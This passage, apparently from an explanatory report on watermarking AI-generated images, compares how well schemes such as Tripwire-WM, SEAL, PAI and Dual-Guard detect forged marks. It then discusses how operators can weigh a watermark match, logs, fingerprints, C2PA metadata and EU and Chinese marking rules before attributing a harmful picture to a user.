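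The verifier flagged at most 1.0% of genuine pictures as forged, whether they were untouched or had any of seven kinds of damage, while the cosine test flagged nearly every blurred one. Tripwire-WM accepted between 85.5% and 99.1% of the damaged pictures. Its rate was never more than 3.1 percentage points below the rate for the mark alone, and in a few cases it was up to about 4 points higher. An extra check can't make an unreadable mark readable, so those gains must come from differences between the pictures in the two tests.

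When the generator and the forger both used SDXL, the verifier accepted at most 2.4% of either kind of forgery and flagged 80% to 98%. It raised false alarms on at most 1.2% of genuine pictures.

As with SemBind, the main drawback is the draft, which doubles the time to release a picture to about 6 seconds. Checking a picture takes 20.8 seconds instead of 19.5. Wang and colleagues found no measurable loss of picture quality.

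### Forgers who know the design

A forger who knows how Tripwire-WM works might try to avoid the alert by corrupting the sizes, so that the summary is unreadable and the verdict is Unverified. In tests of this attack, a verifier relying on the summary alone returned Unverified for up to 95.2% of the forgeries.

The verifier therefore runs a second check whenever it can't read the summary. If the reference size at position $j$ is $g_j$, the operator wrote either $g_j$ or its mirror image, and the average of the two doesn't depend on which:

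$$\bar a_j=\frac{g_j+\mathrm{Flip}(g_j)}{2}$$

For 0.30 and 1.19 the average is 0.74. The verifier calculates this average for every position and measures how well the recovered sizes $u_j$ follow it:

$$T=\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{corr}(u,\bar a)$$

where $d$ is the number of noise values and corr is the ordinary correlation. Damage weakens the correlation in a genuine picture but leaves some of it, while sizes that the forger made up have no reason to follow the averages at all. The verifier gives the verdict Forged if $T$ is below 2. The lowest value that Wang and colleagues found in a genuine picture with an unreadable summary was 3.7.

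With this check, 13.6% of the forgeries stayed Unverified in one version of the attack, and at most 2.4% did in each of the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a forger with more accurate inversion could do better. Avoiding the alert didn't help these forgeries pass as genuine, since the verifier accepted no more of them than of ordinary regeneration forgeries.

The hashing network is a more serious weak point. A forger who knows it can make small changes to a harmful picture until its summary matches the lighthouse's. Wang and colleagues built theirs on three public image-recognition networks, and these are the highest acceptance rates they measured for forgers with different amounts of knowledge:

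| What the forger knows | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|
| None of the three networks, attacks a different one | 1.4% |
| One of the three | 9.2% |
| All three | 60.2% |
| The complete hashing network | 82.6% |

The operator therefore has to keep secret both the finished network and the choice of networks it builds on. Wang and colleagues published their choice to let others repeat the experiments, so a real operator would need to choose different networks or train private ones. This secret has no mathematical protection comparable to the cryptography that protects the key. An outside verification service also needs a copy of the network, and if the service answers queries from anyone, its answers would gradually reveal how the network behaves.

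Another check could limit the damage from a leak. The verifier lightly cleans the picture with a diffusion model and computes the summary again. Cleaning tends to remove changes that a forger tuned to the hashing network, so a forged picture's summary shifts sharply, while a genuine picture's summary hardly shifts. In the tests, the check stopped every such forgery, but it also flagged 0.4% of undamaged genuine pictures and at most 2.0% of damaged ones. Wang and colleagues don't count the check among Tripwire-WM's guarantees, because attackers have found ways around similar cleaning methods in other systems.

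Like SemBind, Tripwire-WM may also accept small edits to Bob's own picture, which the tests didn't cover.

### Other marks that can raise an alarm

SEAL gives only a yes-or-no result, but it could probably also report an attempted forgery. The seven signs behind each patch of noise allow only 128 possibilities, so a verifier with the key can try them all, which takes 131,072 comparisons for a whole picture. Arabi and colleagues use this search to find edited areas in pictures that the verifier has already accepted. In a regeneration forgery, the same search should show that most patches are the operator's but belong to a different caption, although they didn't test it for that purpose.

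SEAL also did worse than Tripwire-WM as a plain yes-or-no test in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Even at its stricter setting, SEAL accepted 7.6% of regeneration forgeries made from captions, while Tripwire-WM accepted less than 2%. SEAL also accepted only 72% of damaged genuine pictures, compared with 95% to 98% for Tripwire-WM.

*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAI, a watermarking scheme that can report an attempted forgery. The operator uses the user's key to set the initial noise and to nudge the first few steps of generation. The verifier retraces those steps and compares the noise it recovers with the noise the key should have produced. It checks the direction of the difference as well as its size, because attempts to remove a mark push the noise in a different direction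 from attempts to forge one.

Liu and colleagues report that PAI flagged every regeneration and imprinting forgery. In the retest by Wang and colleagues, where the forger had the operator's model, it flagged 11.4% of regeneration forgeries and no imprinting forgeries, and accepted almost all the rest. It also flagged 8.6% of damaged genuine pictures. The retest doesn't explain the gap, but an operator shouldn't rely on the original figures without repeating the test on its own model. Another weakness is that the key alone determines the sign of every noise value in PAI's formula, so all of Bob's pictures start from the same signs, as they would with a reused nonce.

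*Dual-Guard* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a Gaussian Shading mark with a second mark that a trained network writes into the finished latent before decoding. A forger who regenerates a picture copies the first mark but not the second, and the verifier flags the mismatch. In the test, it flagged all 2,400 regeneration forgeries and only 0.1% of untouched genuine pictures. It also flagged 99.9% of pictures with local edits, which Tripwire-WM may miss. It located the edits much less precisely, marking 54% of the picture on average when only 13% had changed.

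These results depend on a stored record of about 64 kilobytes per picture, or 64 terabytes for a billion pictures. Xie and colleagues also assume that the verifier knows which record to compare, and they didn't test imprinting. The second mark changes the picture noticeably, with a typical pixel error of nearly 5% of the brightness range, although users never see the version without it. False alarms after ordinary compression are the largest unknown, because the tests measured false alarms only on untouched pictures. Untouched genuine pictures matched on 94% of the second mark's bits on average, and the threshold is 89%, which leaves little room for damage.

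## Deciding whether a trace points to the right person

Suppose someone reports a harmful picture, the verifier finds Bob's mark in it, and no defence flags the mark as forged. The operator now has to decide whether Bob made the picture. The match alone doesn't prove that he did, because verifiers also accept some forgeries. How much it counts against Bob depends on the kind of mark, how common forgery is, and what other records the operator has.

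### What a match adds

Imagine 1,000 harmful pictures: 900 that users made with the operator's generator, and 100 that forgers made to look like users' work. The 10% is an invented figure. The acceptance rates come from the test of Gaussian Shading++ by Wang and colleagues, in which the forger had the operator's own model and regenerated pictures from users' noise:

| Defence and source pictures | Genuine pictures accepted, of 900 | Forgeries accepted, of 100 | Forged share of accepted pictures |
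|---|---|---|---|
| None, captions | 900 | 96.9 | 9.7% |
| SemBind, captions | 899.1 | 46.2 | 4.9% |
| Tripwire-WM, captions | 891 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| Tripwire-WM, user prompts | 892.8 | 11.3 | 1.2% |

To get the last column, divide the accepted forgeries by all the accepted pictures. If $\pi$ is the share of forgeries before the check, $f$ the acceptance rate for forgeries and $g$ the acceptance rate for genuine pictures, then

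$$P(\text{forged}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi f}{\pi f+(1-\pi)g}$$

For SemBind this is $0.0462/(0.0462+0.8991)\approx4.9\%$.

With no defence, checking for the mark lowers the forged share only from 10% to 9.7%. A match multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by $g/f$, which is 1.03 with no defence, 2.2 with SemBind and 55 with Tripwire-WM. Without a defence, a match is good evidence that the picture's noise came from Bob's account, but almost no evidence about who used that noise.

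Tripwire-WM's factor of 55 drops to about 9 on user prompts, and lower still if the harmful picture resembles what Bob asked for. In the most similar tenth of cases, nearly 3% of accepted pictures would be forged. If a forger obtained the secret hashing network, about 8.5% of accepted pictures would be forged at the highest acceptance rate in the tests, which is not much better than having no defence.

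The starting share matters just as much:

| Forged share before the check | No defence | SemBind | Tripwire-WM, captions | Tripwire-WM, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 49% | 32% | 1.8% | 10% |

An operator can't count its own traces to find what share are forged, because the forgeries that pass look genuine. The share also differs from case to case, because forgers choose whom to frame. A politician or journalist who posts AI-generated pictures under her own name probably faces a higher risk than an anonymous user with no enemies. An average across all users would understate the risk to the people forgers are most likely to frame.

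The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common forgeries are. With Gaussian Shading++ on captions, Tripwire-WM flagged 93.9% of these forgeries and 1.0% of genuine pictures. If 10% of the pictures are forged, about 9% of the alarms will be false. If only 1% are forged, about half will be. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the records, but it doesn't clear Bob on its own.

The calculation also leaves out edited copies of Bob's own pictures, which would be misleading to label either "genuine" or "forged". The operator has to check what it recorded when he made the request to find out what he asked for.

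### What the account's log can show

A forger who works on another computer never sends the harmful prompt to the operator, so the operator's log has no entry for the harmful picture. The log does have an entry for the lighthouse picture whose noise the forger copied, so an investigator who looks up the number in the mark will find an entry under Bob's account whether or not he is guilty. The investigator needs to check whether that entry describes the harmful picture.

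To show whether a trace points to the right person, the log must record the account, the time, the picture's number or nonce, and something about the picture's content. The prompt helps, but a copy of the picture or a compact description of it is better, because a picture can show things that its prompt didn't mention.

| What the operator finds | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
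| An entry that describes the harmful picture | Somebody using Bob's account requested it | Who was using the account |
| An entry under the same number for a different picture | Somebody reused the noise or heavily edited the picture | Who did so, including Bob himself |
| An entry under the same number with no record of content | The noise came from a picture made with Bob's account | Whether the harmful picture is that picture |
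| No entry, although the operator should have one | A reading error, a gap in the log or misuse of the key | Which of these happened |
| No entry, because the operator has deleted it | Nothing about the content | Everything that the log could have settled |

An entry that describes the harmful picture is the strongest evidence in the table. But it identifies an account, not a person, since someone else may have stolen Bob's password or borrowed his laptop. Login times, network addresses and payment records can help show who was using the account.

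An entry for a different picture shows that the operator's generator didn't make the harmful picture in that request. It doesn't fully clear Bob, because he could have regenerated the harmful picture at home from his own lighthouse picture, perhaps so he could blame a forger. But the mark no longer points to him more than to anyone else who had that picture.

Bob may also present the lighthouse picture himself and show that it carries the same number. Operators that follow the rules for these marks never give two pictures the same number, so two unrelated scenes with one number can't both have come straight from the generator. But the pair doesn't show which picture is the original. A guilty user could generate the harmful picture first, regenerate a lighthouse from its noise, and present the lighthouse as the source. A dated public post helps Bob only somewhat, because he could have prepared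 the lighthouse before releasing the harmful picture. The operator's record of the content, made when the picture was generated, avoids this problem.

The same rule helps when several harmful pictures lead to Bob. A forger can make five pictures almost as easily as one, so five matches aren't necessarily stronger evidence against him than one. If all five carry the same number, at most one of them can be the operator's original output. If they carry five different numbers, a forger would have needed five of Bob's pictures, so the operator should check each entry separately.

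### Comparing a picture with its record

*SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's paper on its own watermark, describes a compact way to keep such records. A network turns each generated picture into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, which the operator stores. Similar pictures have similar fingerprints, so the operator can recognise a picture after compression or cropping. To protect against forgery, the paper suggests accepting a picture only if it carries the right mark and matches a stored fingerprint.

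The two methods fail in different ways. A regenerated picture keeps Bob's mark but shows something new, so it should not match his fingerprint. Unrelated pictures sometimes match a fingerprint by accident, and the team notes that this happens more often as the database grows.

An operator can avoid most of the growth in accidental matches by comparing a picture only with the record that its watermark points to. Suppose that two unrelated pictures have matching fingerprints once in 100,000 comparisons. A search through a billion records would then give about 10,000 accidental matches, but a comparison with that single record would give one only once in 100,000 times. Accepting a match with any stored picture would be a much weaker check, because the forger's picture would only have to resemble something that somebody once generated.

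Fingerprints, like content-bound marks, can miss small edits. A full copy would show such an edit, as would a second copy generated from the stored prompt and noise. The investigator should therefore treat a clear mismatch as evidence that Bob didn't request the picture, but look more closely before concluding from a match that he did.

### Who had the source picture

A forger needs at least one of Bob's marked pictures, so the operator should find out where the source picture has been. The number in the mark identifies that picture, and an image search may show whether Bob posted it.

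If the picture was public, anyone could have used it to forge the watermark. That doesn't show that anyone did, since many people who break the rules also post harmless pictures. If Bob never posted it publicly, far fewer people could have forged the watermark: those with access to his account or devices, those he sent the picture to privately, and those inside the operator's company. A private picture therefore raises the probability that Bob was responsible, but it is hard to establish that a picture stayed private, because a friend may have forwarded it or an app may have uploaded it to a shared album.

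Dates can rule out some explanations. If the harmful picture was circulating before the source picture left Bob's account, an outsider could not have copied the noise from a public post. If the harmful picture appeared a year after a popular post, many people could have copied the noise.

### Signed metadata

Some generators also attach a signed record to the picture's file. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that OpenAI has included the SynthID watermark in its pictures since May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata.

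A C2PA record can include which tool made a file and when. Its signature covers a hash, a short code calculated from the file's content, so the signature becomes invalid if someone attaches the record to a different picture. Watermarks in the initial noise lack this protection unless the operator also binds them to the picture's content. If the harmful picture has a valid signature from the operator and the signing key is safe, the operator's system signed that exact content. The operator would still need its log to connect the file with an account.

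The harmful picture will often have no signed record. The record is stored in the file's metadata, which a screenshot doesn't copy and many websites remove on upload. A forgery made on another computer doesn't have the operator's signature either. A missing record is therefore evidence of forgery only if a genuine picture would probably have kept its record.

Suppose again that 10% of the pictures are forgeries, none of which has the operator's signature. If 90% of genuine pictures have lost theirs by the time someone reports them, the forged share among unsigned pictures is

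$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.9}\approx 11\%$$

which is hardly different from 10%. If people sent in original files and only 20% of genuine ones had lost their signatures, the share would be 36%. An investigator should therefore ask for the earliest available copy of the file, and ask how it travelled, before reading anything into missing metadata.

A signature from somebody else can be more informative. A careless forger may leave a record that names another image tool. Some cameras also sign their photographs. If a photograph carries Bob's mark and a camera-signed original of it exists, that original would be strong evidence of imprinting.

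### How long to keep the records

All of this depends on records that the operator may have deleted. Prompts can reveal illnesses, sexual interests, political plans and the names of other people, so a log that links prompts to accounts is dangerous if it leaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. *SynthID-Image* suggests keeping fingerprints only for a set period, because of the cost of storing them and the accidental matches in a large database.

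With PRC and Gaussian Shading++, the verifier needs only the key to read a mark, and can still name Bob's account years after the operator has deleted the entry that would have cleared him. A forger could exploit this by choosing an old picture. In the original Gaussian Shading, the operator also needs the picture's nonce, so it can no longer read the mark once it deletes that record.

An operator should not accuse a user based on a mark alone if it no longer has a record of the picture the mark came from. For example, if it keeps descriptions of pictures for one year, it needs other evidence to accuse someone over a mark from a three-year-old picture. It can also keep a small description for longer than it keeps the prompt. A 128-bit summary like the one in Tripwire-WM takes up 16 bytes, so a billion of them would fit in 16 gigabytes. This summary reveals far less about Bob than his prompt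 does, but it is still linked to his account and is too coarse to detect small edits.

With Tripwire-WM itself, the evidence about the content of Bob's picture lasts as long as the mark does, because the summary is in the noise. The operator then has to keep both its log of picture numbers and the version of the hashing network that made each summary.

Once somebody disputes a trace, the operator should preserve the relevant log entries before its normal deletion schedule removes them. It should also restrict who can change the log, because an employee who could rewrite an entry could frame Bob without altering an image.

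### What deployed systems trace

Most published evidence on tracing images to accounts comes from research prototypes. *SynthID-Image* is the most detailed description of a system in wide use. The system's external version embeds a 136-bit message, called the payload, in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. An account number fits easily, since 33 bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different one.

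The watermark has room for an account number, but Google may not store one there. The paper describes payloads that distinguish between generative models, and between companies that use the watermark as a service. It discusses user numbers when commenting on Gaussian Shading, but doesn't say that Google's own deployment uses them. Its system also detects the watermark and reads the payload separately, so a detector can report that a picture is AI-generated without reading any identifier.

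If an operator did use such a payload for accounts, reading errors could also point to the wrong person. Google DeepMind's team tested 30 kinds of alteration and read 99.6% of the bits correctly on average. This fell to 98.1% at the strongest settings, and to 89.5% for combined alterations at those settings, or about 14 wrong bits out of 136. The team measured this without error correction, which an operator would need to add because a single wrong bit turns a plain account number into that of a different account. The team also recommends that the decoder give no answer when more than one payload is plausible.

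The team doesn't trust the coin-toss calculation for marks of this kind, because a trained network's output bits often don't behave like fair coins. It compares each picture with $n$ known unmarked pictures instead:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

With $n$ unmarked pictures, the smallest value this can give is $1/(n+1)$, so an operator needs about a million of them to support a claim of one in a million. The result holds only if the picture being checked resembles those unmarked pictures. Like Gaussian Shading's false-positive rate, it doesn't account for forged marks.

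Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. According to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026), the free website recognises pictures, video and audio from Google and from its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Its results indicate which company's tools made a file. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) describes a typical use. The British fact-checking charity found a SynthID mark in a supposed photograph of the home secretary and concluded that someone had made it with OpenAI's tools. The charity could debunk the picture without knowing who had made it.

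Two weeks after the detector opened, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had described five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

These cases are not evidence that anyone forged a mark, because more ordinary causes could have produced the same results. The detector may have been wrong, or somebody may have retouched a real photograph with an AI tool without the politician knowing, in which case "edited" would be correct. The cases do show why a person who disputes a result needs evidence beyond the result itself, such as the original file and its editing history.

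Earlier checks through Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave inconsistent answers. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) tested one image repeatedly and first got the answer that Google's AI had manipulated it, then later that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking outlet, found that the answer depended on earlier uploads in the same chat. Gemini failed to detect the watermark in a video if the user had first uploaded an image without one. Lead Stories suspected that the problem was in the link between the chatbot and the detector, not in the watermark.

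An investigator can guard against such problems by using a standalone detector, repeating the check, and saving the exact file with the result. The date of the check and the detector's version matter too. *SynthID-Image* explains that an operator can keep updating its detector after release, so the same picture may produce a different result a month later.

### What the law requires

European law requires operators to mark pictures as AI-generated, a narrower task than tracing them to users. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that generators on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-readable format. A company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

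Under the EU's technical standard, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, the marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as feasible. The duty to mark content covers text, pictures, audio and video. It exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the input, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime.

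An operator can meet the duty to identify AI-generated content with one mark for all its users. If it also puts account numbers in pictures, it needs a separate justification for the privacy risk. It is less clear whether a mark that strangers can copy onto real photographs counts as "reliable" under the standard. Arguably it does not, but a regulator could read the word to mean only that a detector finds the mark in the operator's own output.

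The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code of practical steps for meeting these duties. The law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for companies that have to show compliance. Following it would help an operator answer a regulator's questions about marking, but would not establish that Bob made a particular picture.

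China's marking mandate is closer to tracing, since it is meant to support both traceability and regulatory supervision, according to Cao and colleagues. That gives operators there a stronger reason to keep records that identify users. It also makes forgery more serious, because a false trace could reach the authorities as well as the operator's moderators.

### Lead or proof

There is a reasonable case for treating a trace as proof. Forging a mark takes some effort and a motive, so most harmful pictures that carry a user's mark probably did come from that user. If operators always needed a second source of evidence, every guilty user could claim that someone had forged the mark, and operators that delete their records quickly could rarely act. Employers, platforms and courts already rely on evidence that is sometimes wrong. If a mark is bound to the picture's content and tests show that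 the detector rarely accepts forgeries, the mark may be more reliable than some of that evidence.

But the first part of this argument assumes that forgery is rare, and an undefended mark provides no evidence for that. If an operator bans Bob because 99% of such traces are right, nearly all of its confidence comes from the assumed 1% rate of forgery rather than from the match. The people wrongly accused are also people whom somebody wanted to harm. They can do little to defend themselves because, unlike the operator, they have no key, no access to the log and no way to run the verifier.

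The operator should treat an undefended match as a lead and use the other evidence to decide how far to go. It can remove a harmful picture without blaming anyone. A match justifies preserving the log, looking up the source picture and asking Bob what happened. Before closing his account or naming him to the police, the operator should have a log entry that describes the harmful picture, or comparable evidence from outside the watermark. A content-bound mark that passes its checks is stronger evidence than an ordinary one, but even the 0.2% in the worked example means two wrong accusations in every 1,000, and the figure for user prompts means about 12.

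The wording of the operator's finding also matters, because people who read it later may not know how the mark works. Writing "Bob made this picture" would go beyond what the verifier can establish. It would be more accurate to write that the picture carries the mark of picture number 48,213, which Bob's account generated on 3 May and which is logged as a lighthouse.
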